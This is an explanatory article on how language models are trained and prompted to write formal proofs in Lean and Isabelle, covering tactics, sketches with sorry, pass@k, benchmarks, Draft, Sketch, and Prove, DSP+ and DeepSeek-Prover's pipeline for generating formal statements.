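# Draft, Sketch, and Prove and the Self-play Theorem Prover: how language models are trained to write formal proofs

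## What a formal proof is and how a language model writes one

A formal proof is a mathematical proof written in a programming language, in enough detail for a program called a *proof assistant* to check every step. Lean, Isabelle and Rocq (formerly Coq) are the best-known proof assistants, and Lean is the most popular among mathematicians. An informal proof is the ordinary kind, written in the mix of prose and symbols that textbooks use, and no program can check it mechanically. It can skip any step that a trained reader can supply. Writing a formal proof by hand is slow, specialist work because it must include those steps.

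A language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text how to continue a piece of text, and it can write both English and Lean. It makes mistakes in both, but in Lean the proof assistant catches the faulty steps, so no human has to read them. Even one correct proof among a thousand failures is useful, because the proof assistant can identify it and the model can then train on it. General-purpose models have recently become good enough at writing Lean to be useful in research. Taylor (2026) reports in *Lean for the working mathematician* that more than a dozen people in Taylor's research community have verified their papers in Lean, an effort that only got going in February 2026.

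### One proof, line by line

Problem B1 of the 1988 Putnam competition, a North American contest for undergraduates, concerns products mn where m and n are integers of at least 2. The task is to show that every such product equals rs + rt + st + 1 for some positive integers r, s and t. Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *PutnamBench*, print a proof that OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote in Lean 4, the current version of the language. Here it is with the variables renamed:

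```
theorem putnam_1988_b1 :
    ∀ m ≥ 2, ∀ n ≥ 2, ∃ r s t : ℤ,
      r > 0 ∧ s > 0 ∧ t > 0 ∧
      m * n = r * s + r * t + s * t + 1 := by
  intro m hm n hn
  use m - 1, n - 1, 1
  constructor
  linarith
  constructor
  linarith
  constructor
  linarith
  ring
```

Everything before `:=` is the *statement*, the theorem without its proof. The symbol ∀ means "for all", ∃ means "there exists", ∧ means "and", and ℤ is the set of integers. The word `by` introduces a list of *tactics*, which are commands that each carry out one step of the proof or call an automatic procedure.

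While the tactics run, Lean keeps a list of *goals*. A goal is a fact that still needs a proof, together with its context, the objects and assumptions available for proving it. At the start there is one goal, the whole statement. The line `intro m hm n hn` moves the two numbers into the context, along with the assumptions about them, and gives everything a name. Lean then shows this:

```
m : ℤ
hm : m ≥ 2
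n : ℤ
hn : n ≥ 2
⊢ ∃ r s t : ℤ, r > 0 ∧ s > 0 ∧ t > 0 ∧
    m * n = r * s + r * t + s * t + 1
```

The goal stands after the ⊢ sign and the context above it.

The next line, `use m - 1, n - 1, 1`, contains nearly all of the mathematics. It proposes r = m − 1, s = n − 1 and t = 1, and the goal turns into four claims about those particular numbers, joined by "and". The tactic `constructor` splits off the first claim, m − 1 > 0, as a goal of its own. `linarith`, an automatic procedure for linear inequalities, proves it from the assumption that m is at least 2. The same pair of lines disposes of n − 1 > 0, and then of 1 > 0. One goal remains:

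m · n = (m − 1)(n − 1) + (m − 1) · 1 + (n − 1) · 1 + 1

The tactic `ring` proves identities that follow from the ordinary rules of addition and multiplication. Multiplying out the right-hand side gives mn − m − n + 1 + m − 1 + n − 1 + 1, which simplifies to mn. No goals are left, so the proof is complete.

A bug in `linarith` would not make Lean accept a false theorem. Each tactic builds part of a *proof term*, a record of the argument in Lean's underlying logic, and a small program called the *kernel* checks that term. The kernel does nothing else, according to the Lean Language Reference. The manual's chapter on tactics, *Tactic Proofs*, notes that the worst a faulty tactic can cause is a confusing error message. Anyone who distrusts the kernel can write another one, which *What is the kernel?*, a guide to Lean's internals, describes as more than an afternoon's work but within reach of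 an amateur.

The kernel confirms only that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. A statement may still not mean what its author thinks it means, as Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor warn in *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*.

### Leaving a gap with `have` and `sorry`

Here is the same proof with the final identity moved to the front and left unproved:

```
theorem putnam_1988_b1 :
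    ∀ m ≥ 2, ∀ n ≥ 2, ∃ r s t : ℤ,
      r > 0 ∧ s > 0 ∧ t > 0 ∧
      m * n = r * s + r * t + s * t + 1 := by
  intro m hm n hn
  have key : m * n =
      (m - 1) * (n - 1) + (m - 1) * 1 + (n - 1) * 1 + 1 := by
    sorry
  use m - 1, n - 1, 1
  constructor
  linarith
  constructor
  linarith
  constructor
  linarith
  exact key
```

The tactic `have` states an intermediate claim and opens a new goal for it. The indented lines underneath should prove that goal. The claim then joins the context under the name `key`, and the last line, `exact key`, uses it to close the main goal. Here the keyword `sorry`, which marks a gap, replaces the indented proof. Lean accepts the file but issues a warning.

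Such a file proves only that the theorem follows if `key` is true. Human users also work this way. *Basics*, a chapter of a Lean textbook, recommends outlining a calculation with `sorry` at every step and making sure that Lean accepts the outline before justifying the steps. Such an outline is called a *sketch*, and each intermediate claim in it is a *subgoal*. Replacing the `sorry` above with `ring` would complete the proof.

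A finished proof cannot contain `sorry`. The keyword relies on a special axiom, `sorryAx`, which can prove anything according to the Lean manual, so it works for false claims as well as true ones. Mathlib's *Control flow* page notes that the command `#print axioms` shows whether a theorem depends on this axiom. *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* (Jiang, Welleck and colleagues, 2022), which uses Isabelle, treats `sorry` and a similar keyword, `oops`, as cheating and rejects any proof that contains either.

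### Libraries

Almost all formal proofs build on existing work. Lean users draw on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and proved theorems. Rothgang (2026), in *Introduction to Mathlib*, counts 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions, many of them automatically generated, from 770 contributors. The library covers most of an undergraduate mathematics degree and a good deal of graduate mathematics. Isabelle's counterpart is the Archive of Formal Proofs, which is refereed like a scientific journal. Its *Statistics* page lists 1,024 entries with about 325,400 lemmas. A language model can cite results from these libraries and learn from their proofs, though they are a small source of examples compared with the informal mathematics on the internet.

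An example from *MiniF2F* (Zheng, Han and Polu, 2021) shows how much the library and the tactics matter. The task is to prove that ab ≤ 1 whenever a² + b² = 2. GPT-f, an early theorem-proving model from OpenAI, did it in one line of Lean. It called `nlinarith`, an automatic procedure for nonlinear inequalities, and passed it as hints the facts that a², b² and (a − b)² are never negative. The proof depends on the last hint, since expanding (a − b)² ≥ 0 gives 2ab ≤ a² + b² = 2. Without hints `nlinarith` fails on this problem, so the model had to generate them.

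Zheng and colleagues also ran GPT-f in Metamath, a proof assistant with no tactics, where even simple arithmetic takes many small steps. GPT-f found no proof of this inequality there. With the same computing budget at test time, it solved 24.6% of the test problems on the first attempt in Lean and 1.3% in Metamath. Zheng and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to Lean's tactics, which seems right, judging by this example.

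### Writing the whole proof or searching for it

GPT-4 wrote all nine tactic lines of the Putnam proof before Lean checked any of them, which is called *whole-proof generation*. Its prompt contained a few simple theorems with their proofs, followed by the new statement. The model isn't shown the list of goals as it writes, so it has to track them implicitly. For instance, it has to predict that `constructor` will leave a goal that `linarith` can close. If any line is wrong, Lean rejects the attempt.

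The alternative is *tree search*, which builds the proof one tactic at a time. The model receives the current goals and suggests several possible next tactics, and Lean runs each of them. The search program discards the tactics that raise an error. Each of the others produces a new set of goals, which becomes a new branch of the tree. The program keeps the open branches in a queue, picks the most promising one, and gets more suggestions from the model there. It repeats this until a branch has no goals left or the budget runs out. On the Putnam problem, a search could try `use m, n, 1`, fail to prove the final identity, and go back to try `use m - 1, n - 1, 1`.

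Search gives the model accurate information at every step and can recover from a bad step, but it requires many calls to the model. In experiments by Zheng's team, a single search could expand 128 sets of goals with 16 suggested tactics for each, or up to 2,048 suggestions. Jiang and colleagues note that this is why the models in search systems of that period were fairly small, with fewer than a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). Whole-proof generation needs only one long output per attempt, which makes much larger models practical.

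### Counting attempts: pass@k

Models write proofs with some randomness, so a second attempt at the same problem can succeed where the first failed. Researchers therefore report *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled proofs is accepted.

For a single problem the arithmetic is simple. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. An attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

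1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a problem once in a thousand tries (p = 0.001), its chance of success is 0.1% with one attempt and about 9.5% with 100. With 3,200 attempts, the number *STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025) uses for its headline results, the chance is about 96%.

The formula applies to a single problem, and its prediction can be far off if p is the average success rate over a benchmark. Suppose a model always solves half of the problems and never solves the other half. Its pass@1 and pass@100 are both 50%, but the formula with p = 0.5 predicts a pass@100 of almost 100%.

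*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that using the observed success rate as p in the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k gives too low a figure on average. The curve (1 − p)^k bends upward, so errors in p that cancel out on average still inflate the estimated chance that all k proofs fail. This bias can be avoided by sampling n proofs, with n at least k, and counting the number c that pass. If k of those n proofs are drawn without replacement, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. This chance is the estimate.

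An "attempt" is one piece of text in whole-proof generation, but in tree search it is an entire search, which may include thousands of suggestions. Two systems given the same number of attempts, k, can therefore use very different amounts of computing.

### Three benchmarks

A *prover* is a model that takes a formal statement and writes a proof of it. Most comparisons between provers use one or more of three collections of statements.

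miniF2F, from Zheng's team, has 488 problems, of which 244 are for validation (trying out and tuning a method) and 244 for testing. Each half has 80 problems from school-level contests up to the International Mathematical Olympiad, 130 from an existing dataset of informal problems called MATH, and 34 from other sources. Algebra, number theory and inequalities dominate, because geometry and combinatorics are hard to state formally. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, found discrepancies between the formal and informal versions of more than half the problems and published a corrected edition, miniF2F-v2.

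*ProofNet* (Azerbayev, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) is closer to university mathematics. It contains 371 exercises, mostly from undergraduate textbooks, in subjects such as analysis, abstract algebra and topology. Each has a formal statement, originally in the older Lean 3, and an informal statement and proof. Like miniF2F, ProofNet has a validation part and a test part. Dong and Ma add the validation parts of both to their training problems in Lean and report scores on the test parts.

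PutnamBench takes its problems from the Putnam competition and had 640 at its release in 2024. The University of Texas at Austin's *PutnamBench* page now lists 672 in Lean 4, 640 in Isabelle and 412 in Rocq, so scores from different dates may be out of different totals. The benchmark has no split, though its maintainers mention one as a possible addition. About 60% of Putnam problems ask for an answer as well as a proof. In miniF2F, the statement includes the answer, which can remove most of the difficulty. PutnamBench stores the answer separately, so researchers can choose whether to supply it or make the model find it.

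### A way of prompting and a way of training

Draft, Sketch, and Prove (DSP) is a way of prompting existing models. Jiang's team gave a large language model a few worked examples and an informal proof, the *draft*, and had it write a formal sketch with gaps, which an off-the-shelf automatic prover then tried to fill. DSP doesn't change the models' weights (their parameters), so the models don't improve as they work through more problems. The Self-play Theorem Prover (STP), by contrast, is a way of training a model. Dong and Ma have one model both invent new statements and try to prove them, and they update its weights using the results that pass the checker. Training a model on its own successful answers is more broadly called "self-taught" training, and STP is a case of it in which the model also writes some of the problems.

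## How Draft, Sketch, and Prove turns an informal proof into a formal one

When Jiang and colleagues designed DSP in 2022, there was very little data for training a model to translate informal proofs into formal ones. The largest collection of formal proofs, written in Isabelle, was less than 0.6 gigabytes, and no large collection paired informal proofs with their formal versions. But large language models had already been trained on a lot of informal mathematics, and DSP makes use of that training.

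Each problem comes with an informal statement and a formal one, and DSP tackles it in three stages: drafting, sketching and proving. A person or a language model writes the draft, which is an informal proof. A language model then turns the draft into a formal sketch that leaves gaps in the proof. This step is a form of *autoformalization*, machine translation from informal mathematics into a formal language. Finally, an automatic prover tries to fill the gaps, and the attempt fails if any remain.

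### From draft to sketch

The example that Jiang and colleagues use to explain the method is the inequality 10a ≤ 28a² + 1, for every real number a. The draft completes the square. It is enough to show that 28a² − 10a + 1 is never negative. Expanding a suitable square gives

(a − 5/28)² = a² − (10/28)a + (5/28)²

A square is never negative, so the right-hand side isn't either. Multiplying by 28 gives 0 ≤ 28a² − 10a + 25/28. Since 25/28 is less than 1, replacing it with 1 makes the expression larger, and the inequality follows.

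The draft goes into a prompt for Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model of the time. The prompt opens with three other problems, each with its informal statement, informal proof, formal statement and finished sketch. After them come the informal statement, the draft and the formal statement of the new problem, and Codex continues the pattern by writing the missing sketch. For this inequality the sketch looks as follows, with the comments shortened and `GAP` marking each missing proof:

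```
theorem
  fixes a :: real
  shows "10 * a ≤ 28 * a^2 + 1"
proof -
  (* suffices: 0 ≤ 28a^2 - 10a + 1 *)
  have c0: "0 ≤ 28*a^2 - 10*a + 1"
  proof -
    (* expand the square of a - 5/28 *)
    have c1: "(a - 5/28)^2 = a^2 - 10/28*a + (5/28)^2" GAP
    (* a square is never negative *)
    have c2: "0 ≤ a^2 - 10/28*a + (5/28)^2" using c1 GAP
    (* multiply by 28 and simplify *)
    have c3: "0 ≤ 28*a^2 - 10*a + 28*(5/28)^2" using c2 GAP
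    have c4: "0 ≤ 28*a^2 - 10*a + 28*((5/28)*(5/28))" using c3 GAP
    have c5: "0 ≤ 28*a^2 - 10*a + 25/28" using c4 GAP
    (* 25/28 < 1 *)
    show ?thesis using c5 GAP
  qed
  show ?thesis GAP
qed
```

Isabelle's `have` works like Lean's. `using c1` passes an earlier claim to whatever fills the gap, and `show ?thesis` stands for the claim the current block has to prove. Isabelle ignores everything between `(*` and `*)`. These comments are pieces of the draft, each placed just before the formal lines that correspond to it. The worked examples in the prompt have the same layout, so Codex copies a piece of the draft and then formalizes it.

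All seven gaps are routine. Expanding the brackets proves c1, and c2 holds because the left-hand side of c1 is a square. Multiplying by 28 gives c3. c4 only rewrites (5/28)² as a product, a step textbooks would skip, and c5 calculates 28 · 25/784 = 25/28. The last two gaps need 25/28 < 1 and a rearrangement. Small steps make each gap easier to close but add places where the proof can fail. If an automatic prover closed each gap 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would complete a sketch with seven gaps only 48% of the time.

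### The same sketch in Lean

Here is the outline in Lean 4, with `sorry` in each gap and c3, c4 and c5 merged into one claim:

```
theorem square_example (a : ℝ) :
    10 * a ≤ 28 * a ^ 2 + 1 := by
  have c0 : 0 ≤ 28 * a ^ 2 - 10 * a + 1 := by
    -- expand the square of a - 5/28
    have c1 : (a - 5 / 28) ^ 2
        = a ^ 2 - 10 / 28 * a + (5 / 28) ^ 2 := by
      sorry
    -- a square is never negative
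    have c2 : 0 ≤ a ^ 2 - 10 / 28 * a + (5 / 28) ^ 2 := by
      sorry
    -- multiply by 28 and simplify
    have c3 : 0 ≤ 28 * a ^ 2 - 10 * a + 25 / 28 := by
      sorry
    -- 25/28 < 1
    sorry
  sorry
```

The tactic `ring` closes the first gap. `linarith [sq_nonneg (a - 5 / 28)]` closes the second, where `sq_nonneg` is Mathlib's theorem that squares are never negative. Plain `linarith` closes the other three. `nlinarith` can prove the whole theorem in one line when given the same hint about (a − 5/28)². The number 5/28 is the only part of the argument that takes thought, and it comes from the draft.

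### What Sledgehammer does with a gap

The automatic prover in DSP is mostly Sledgehammer, a tool that comes with Isabelle and connects it to powerful external provers. These provers work in simpler logics than Isabelle's, so Sledgehammer translates the goal, together with a selection of facts from the library, and runs several provers on the translation at once. The selection contains hundreds of facts, according to the current user's guide, *Hammering Away* (Blanchette, 2025). One of the filters that choose them scores each fact by the symbols it shares with the goal, giving rare symbols more weight.

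The translation leaves out most type information, such as whether a symbol stands for a number or a set, because it would swamp the formulas. As a result, an external prover sometimes finds a proof that is not valid in Isabelle. Sledgehammer's co-developer Paulson writes in *Three Years of Experience with Sledgehammer* that its output "cannot be trusted, but it does not need to be trusted". Sledgehammer discards the external proof and keeps only the list of facts it used. A weaker prover inside Isabelle, called Metis, then looks for its own proof using only those facts, and the kernel checks every step. Paulson (2022) recalls in *Sledgehammer* that the developers had first tried to translate the external proofs and failed.

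Suppose the goal is to prove that any natural number divisible by 4 is divisible by 2. Sledgehammer returns one line, `by (meson dvd_trans even_numeral)`, which calls a small built-in prover similar to Metis and gives it the library facts that divisibility is transitive and that 4 is even. Blanchette describes Sledgehammer as good at short proofs that combine a handful of existing lemmas, as this one does. A competition problem usually needs more than that, but a short proof of this kind may be enough to fill a single gap in a good sketch.

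Jiang and colleagues noticed that Sledgehammer sometimes fails on goals that a simple tactic can close. Their automatic prover therefore tries 11 common tactics first, with a limit of 10 seconds, and calls Sledgehammer only if all of them fail. Sledgehammer then runs for up to 120 seconds with five external provers. Without any sketch, adding the tactics raised the success rate on the miniF2F test problems from 10.4% to 20.9%.

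### Sketches before language models

People were writing formal sketches long before 2022. *Formal Proof Sketches* (Wiedijk, 2004) introduced the idea for Mizar, another proof assistant. A formal proof sketch stays close to the wording of an informal proof but is also a skeleton of the full formal one. Wiedijk's later note, *The formal proof sketch challenge*, follows each informal sentence with its Mizar counterpart, much like the comments in DSP. Wiedijk wrote that sketch before completing it into a full formal proof.

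*Ten Formal Proof Sketches*, Wiedijk's collection of these sketches, shows how much an informal proof leaves out. It begins with the classic proof that √2 is irrational: if √2 = a/b in lowest terms, then a² = 2b², so a is even, so b is even too, which is a contradiction. The sketch follows that argument almost clause by clause, but the completed proof is more than twice as long. Among other things, it has to establish that b² is not zero before multiplying both sides by it, and it cites a library fact for nearly every step. In Wiedijk's experience, the hard part of the work in Mizar was finding the right facts, which Sledgehammer automates in Isabelle.

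By 2010 Paulson was teaching students at Cambridge to write the skeleton of an Isabelle proof with `sorry` in the crucial places and then to replace each `sorry` using Sledgehammer or another automatic tool. DSP follows the same routine, except that a language model writes the skeleton instead of a student.

### The 2022 experiment

Jiang and colleagues tested DSP on all 488 problems of miniF2F. For the human drafts, they collected informal proofs from existing sources and wrote the remaining 68 themselves. They also wrote 20 examples of sketching by hand, 10 in algebra and 10 in number theory, all based on validation problems. Each prompt contained three randomly chosen examples. If a problem's name indicated its subject, the examples came from that subject, and no problem appeared as an example in its own prompt.

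Codex wrote 100 sketches per problem. It always chose the most likely next piece of text, so an identical prompt would have given an identical sketch. When there was a single human draft, the sketches varied because the examples in the prompt changed. In the runs with machine drafts, a language model wrote 100 drafts per problem and Codex made one sketch from each. The drafts came from Codex or from Minerva, a Google model trained on mathematical text, in one of three sizes (8, 62 or 540 billion parameters).

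The last column of this table gives the number of problems solved out of 488. The bottom three rows give the results after the team removed a part of the method.

| Method | Validation | Test | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic prover alone | 18.0% | 20.9% | 95 |
| DSP, human drafts | 42.6% | 39.3% | 200 |
| DSP, Minerva 540B drafts | 42.6% | 38.9% | 199 |
| DSP, Minerva 62B drafts | 43.9% | 37.7% | 199 |
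| DSP, Minerva 8B drafts | 40.6% | 35.3% | 185 |
| DSP, Codex drafts | 40.6% | 35.3% | 185 |
| Human drafts, no comments | 37.7% | 36.5% | 181 |
| No drafts and no comments | 38.9% | 34.0% | 178 |
| Human drafts, full proofs instead of sketches | 32.8% | 30.3% | 154 |

On the test problems, human drafts and drafts from the largest Minerva model gave results one problem apart, and both nearly doubled the automatic prover's success rate. The best earlier result in Isabelle was 35.2%, from a system called Thor after training on its own verified proofs. Comparing the rows still reveals a lot about how the method works, though the numbers themselves are now of historical interest.

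### What each part contributed

Leaving gaps in the sketches mattered most. When the worked examples contained complete proofs, Codex wrote complete proofs too, and the number of solved problems fell from 200 to 154. Full DSP solved that many with only 7 sketches per problem. This supports leaving the details to an automatic prover, which can look up library facts and do routine algebra more reliably than Codex.

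Without the comments, the method solved 19 fewer problems, which is a good reason to copy pieces of the draft into the sketch. Without the drafts, it solved 22 fewer, and Jiang and colleagues conclude that drafting is important. But the comments are copied from the draft, so the run without drafts had no comments either. With human drafts but no comments, the method solved only three more problems than with neither, a difference that could easily be chance with one run of each kind. The draft seems to have helped mainly when Codex copied it piece by piece next to the formal lines.

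The drafts also account for a fairly small part of the total gain. Without a draft, sketching and filling gaps solved 178 problems, 83 more than the automatic prover alone. A human draft added 22, and drafts by Codex or the smallest Minerva added 7. This may be partly because a sketch already resembles an informal proof, as the team points out, so a model that writes one directly is also doing some of the drafting.

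### Accepted proofs from wrong drafts

A draft only has to lead to a good sketch, and DSP does not check whether the draft is correct. Jiang and colleagues read 50 randomly chosen Minerva drafts that had led to accepted formal proofs, each for a different problem. They judged that 29 were entirely correct, 16 contained a clear mistake, and 5 were nonsense that merely restated the conclusion.

In 13 of the 21 cases with a faulty draft, the draft hardly mattered because the automatic prover could find a proof by itself. For example, the draft for the claim that 1529 leaves remainder 5 when divided by 6 contained only the statement that this is true by definition, and the automatic prover did the division. In the other 8 cases, Codex corrected the draft while writing the sketch, either by skipping the bad step or by stating a true version of it.

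The team's example of a correction is Bernoulli's inequality, 1 + nx ≤ (1 + x)ⁿ for x > −1 and any natural number n. Minerva's draft is an induction that starts at n = 1, although the natural numbers in Isabelle include 0. The draft also relies on the claim that (1 + nx)ⁿ is at most (1 + x)ⁿ, which is false for x = 1 and n = 2, where the two sides are 9 and 4. Codex's sketch corrects the starting point to 0. The false claim doesn't appear in the formal proof because Sledgehammer proves the induction step by citing a library theorem named `Bernoulli_inequality`. The formal proof is valid, but it uses only the idea of induction from the draft.

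Other formal proofs do follow their drafts closely. To show that a square leaves remainder 0 or 1 when divided by 4, Minerva treated even and odd numbers separately, while the human proof went through the four possible remainders. Codex turned each proof into a sketch, the first split into an even and an odd case and the second built around the set {0, 1, 2, 3}, and the automatic prover completed both.

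So acceptance by Isabelle is weak evidence that the draft is correct. In this sample, 42% of the drafts behind accepted proofs were wrong. The comments in a finished proof may be wrong too, since they come from the draft and Isabelle doesn't check them. Acceptance is better evidence when the automatic prover can't solve the problem without help. Excluding the 23 problems it could solve alone left 27 of the 50, and 21 of those drafts were completely correct, while the other 6 had small errors. This filter is crude, though, since it also removed 8 correct drafts.

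A correct draft can fail, too. The first problem of the first International Mathematical Olympiad, in 1959, asks for a proof that the fraction (21n + 4)/(14n + 3) is always in lowest terms. The human draft writes (a, b) for the greatest common divisor of a and b, as many textbooks do, and reduces (21n + 4, 14n + 3) to (7n + 1, 1) in two steps. In one attempt Codex copied this notation into the sketch. In Isabelle (a, b) is an ordered pair, so the sketch claimed that two different pairs are equal, and no prover could close that gap. A draft from the 62-billion-parameter Minerva spelled out the divisions instead:

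21n + 4 = 1 · (14n + 3) + (7n + 1)

14n + 3 = 2 · (7n + 1) + 1

The sketch included both equations as subgoals, and a simple tactic proved each one. Sledgehammer then completed the proof by deriving the result about the greatest common divisor using ten library facts. DSP never solved the problem when it used the human draft.

### More drafts or more sketches

With a limit of 100 sketches per problem, one can make many drafts and sketch each once, or make a few drafts and sketch each several times. Jiang and colleagues tried various combinations with Minerva 540B and solved the most problems when they made more drafts and fewer sketches of each. The Olympiad problem suggests that this is because sketching a draft again may not help if its notation or choice of steps doesn't suit Isabelle, whereas a new draft may take another route.

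The same effect appeared when Jiang and colleagues doubled the number of attempts per problem to 200. DSP solved 203 problems with 200 sketches of the single human draft, and 209 with two sketches of each of the 100 Minerva drafts. The Minerva drafts overtook the human ones after about 130 attempts. On their conference poster, the team wrote "Diversity helps!" However, a lead of six problems in 488 is small, and the comparison is between one human proof and a hundred machine-written ones. A hundred different human proofs might have done better than either.

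Better drafts, however, soon stopped helping. Minerva 540B is clearly stronger at mathematics than Minerva 62B, yet both led to 199 solved problems. The team hypothesizes that once the drafts are good enough, the method is limited by how well Codex can formalize them and how well the automatic prover can fill the remaining gaps. If so, stronger models in these later stages should help more than better drafts.

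### Stronger models in the three roles

DSP at first performed worse when moved to Lean, where two re-implementations solved at most 28% and 31% of miniF2F. Cao, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving DSP for Advanced Theorem Proving in the Era of Reasoning Models*, attribute this to Aesop, Lean's general-purpose search tactic, which is weaker than Sledgehammer. Their version, DSP+, uses a different language model for each stage. QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length before answering, writes the draft, and DeepSeek-V3 writes the sketch. A tree search then tries to fill each gap using Aesop and BFS-Prover, a 7-billion-parameter model that suggests the next tactic.

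DSP+ solved 52.5% of the miniF2F test problems with one attempt each, 74.2% with 128 and 79.5% with 1,024. On harder benchmarks, with 128 attempts per problem, it solved 32.8% of the ProofNet test problems and 24 of 644 PutnamBench problems. Cao and colleagues trained no model for this, but BFS-Prover had already been trained on formal proofs, so the result doesn't show that prompting alone is enough. Each attempt can also involve a lot of computation. In one of their runs, a single attempt used about 1,500 requests to BFS-Prover for tactics on average. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a single model trained both to sketch proofs and to fill the gaps, had by then solved 88.9% of the miniF2F test problems with 8,192 attempts each.

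Experiments that removed parts of DSP+ fit the bottleneck hypothesis well. With 128 attempts, replacing BFS-Prover with a list of common tactics cut the success rate from 74.2% to 47.5%. Leaving out the draft had a relatively small effect, because DeepSeek-V3 could write a good sketch directly from the formal statement. Human-written proofs did not improve results overall. Drafting mattered more in 2022, when Codex wrote the sketches. Newer models may do much of the drafting inside the sketch.

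DSP+ made two changes to the sketching stage that helped noticeably. First, the sketch lists the earlier facts that each subgoal's proof should need. The search uses only those facts for part of its budget and everything available for the rest, in case the list is wrong. Second, DSP+ repairs sketches that contain errors, whereas in the original DSP a single malformed line made the whole attempt fail. If Lean can't read a subgoal, the program comments out the subgoal and the lines that depend on it. If the subgoal is fine but a line of its proof is faulty, the program puts `sorry` there and leaves the gap to the search.

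Every stage can still fail. One Olympiad problem asks for a proof that f(n) = n for any function f on the positive integers that satisfies f(n + 1) > f(f(n)) for every n. QwQ's draft began by asserting f(1) = 1 without an argument, and the later stages could not repair the proof. Sketches can also mishandle Lean's conventions, such as the rule that 1 − 2 equals 0 for natural numbers. And some gaps look trivial but are hard to close, such as showing that if x and y are natural numbers with xy = 81, then x must be 1, 3, 9, 27 or 81. Later systems split such gaps into smaller ones.

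A gap that never closes can also reveal a mistake in the problem. One miniF2F problem is to find the sum of the digits of n, given that log₂(log₁₆ n) = log₄(log₄ n). The intended answer is 13, from n = 256. DSP+ closed 10 of the 12 subgoals in its sketch, and when Cao and colleagues examined the other two, they found that the formal statement was false. Lean defines the logarithm of 0 as 0, so n = 1 also satisfies the equation, but its digit sum is 1. They found eight faulty statements in the miniF2F test set this way.

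## Where the formal statements to practice on come from

A model that trains on its own proofs, as in STP, needs many formal statements to practice on. Lean checks the model's attempts, so statements that are true and not too hard yield correct proofs to train on. People have written too few formal statements, so most now come from machine translation of ordinary mathematics problems.

### Three shortages

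Formal proofs written by people are scarce. The largest collection in 2022 was under 0.6 gigabytes. *DeepSeek-Prover* (Xin, Guo and colleagues, 2024) used 0.238 billion tokens (word fragments) of proofs from Mathlib. Its starting model had already trained on 120 billion tokens of mathematical text, about 500 times as much.

Statements without proofs are easier to produce, because a statement is only a few lines long and a model can translate it from English. The table below lists the main open collections in Lean. The sizes come from Dong and Ma's *SFT-GRPO Data Overlap as a Post-Training Hyperparameter for Autoformalization* (2026), *Improving Lean4 Autoformalization via Cycle Consistency Fine-tuning* (2026) and *OProver* (2026).

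| Collection | Contents | Size |
|---|---|---|
| NuminaMath | Competition problems | 104,000 |
| LeanWorkbook | Contest-style problems in English and Lean | 140,000 pairs (89,221 without duplicates) |
| FineLeanCorpus | Problems in English and Lean, with difficulty ratings | 509,000 pairs |
| Herald | Material from Mathlib, in English and Lean | 580,000 pairs |
| Leanabell-Prover | Entries gathered from other collections | 1.13 million |
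| OProofs | Statements with machine-written proofs | 1.77 million statements, 6.86 million proofs |

These numbers can't be added together, because the collections overlap. Between 15% and 20% of Leanabell-Prover overlaps with NuminaMath and LeanWorkbook. OProofs starts from several of the other collections, and the 33.7-billion-token training corpus of *daVinci-Prover* (2026) draws on OProofs, NuminaMath and LeanWorkbook. Counts of the same collection also differ. *FormaRL* (2025) puts LeanWorkbook at 25,200 pairs, probably because of a different release or stricter filtering.

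Statements of the right difficulty are harder to get than these sizes suggest. A model learns almost nothing from another proof of a statement it already proves on every attempt, and it has no proof to train on if it never succeeds. For one stage of training, *Pythagoras-Prover* (Leang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) had its prover attempt each problem eight times and kept only the problems it solved between one and five times. The right difficulty therefore depends on the model, and a collection that suits one prover can be too easy for another.

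Most of the available statements are fairly easy. A language model classified 76% of the statements in OProofs as high-school level or below and 4.8% as graduate level. Algebra makes up 59.5% of OProofs. FineLeanCorpus had 285,957 problems when *CriticLean* (2025) introduced it, and only 36,033 of them were rated above 5 on a difficulty scale of 1 to 10.

### How DeepSeek-Prover made its statements

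Xin and colleagues built one of the first large pipelines for turning informal problems into formal statements. They collected 869,659 problems from websites with high-school and undergraduate exercises, exams and competitions, mainly in algebra and number theory. Their 7-billion-parameter model was at first poor at translating these into Lean, so they trained it on an existing dataset in which GPT-4 had described Mathlib's formal statements in English. Reversing each pair gave an English problem with a correct Lean version.

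Many of the translations were trivial, so the model then graded each one from "excellent" to "poor", and the team discarded the two lowest grades. The criteria in the grading prompt are relevance to current research, depth, links to other fields, community needs and innovativeness, which are odd criteria for school exercises. None of them concerns whether the Lean statement matches the original problem.

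Other translations had assumptions that contradict each other. One had the assumption that every complex number z satisfies z² = −1, z³ = −1 and z⁶ = 1. For z = 1, the first equation becomes 1 = −1. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the statement is provable but meaningless. To find such cases, Xin and colleagues replaced the conclusion of each statement with `False` and asked the model to prove it. If the model succeeded, the assumptions were contradictory, so the researchers discarded the statement.

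After both filters, 712,073 statements remained, and at least 20% of them were still incorrect. A prover can use up its whole search budget on an incorrect statement, which has no proof. The team therefore ran two searches for each statement, one for a proof and one for a proof of its negation, and stopped both when either succeeded.

A short example shows how a disproof works. One LeanWorkbook statement claims that f(f(x) + 1) = f(x) + 1 for every function f on the real numbers and every x. The original problem presumably said more about f. The function that is always 0 is a counterexample, since the left side is then 0 and the right side is 1. In Lean:

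```
example : ¬ ∀ (f : ℝ → ℝ) (x : ℝ),
    f (f x + 1) = f x + 1 := by
  intro h
  have h0 := h (fun _ => 0) 0
  norm_num at h0
```

The symbol ¬ means "not". The second tactic applies the false claim to the zero function, and `norm_num`, a tactic for numerical calculation, reduces the result to a contradiction. Xin and colleagues also added proofs of negations to the training data, so even a bad translation could yield a useful example.

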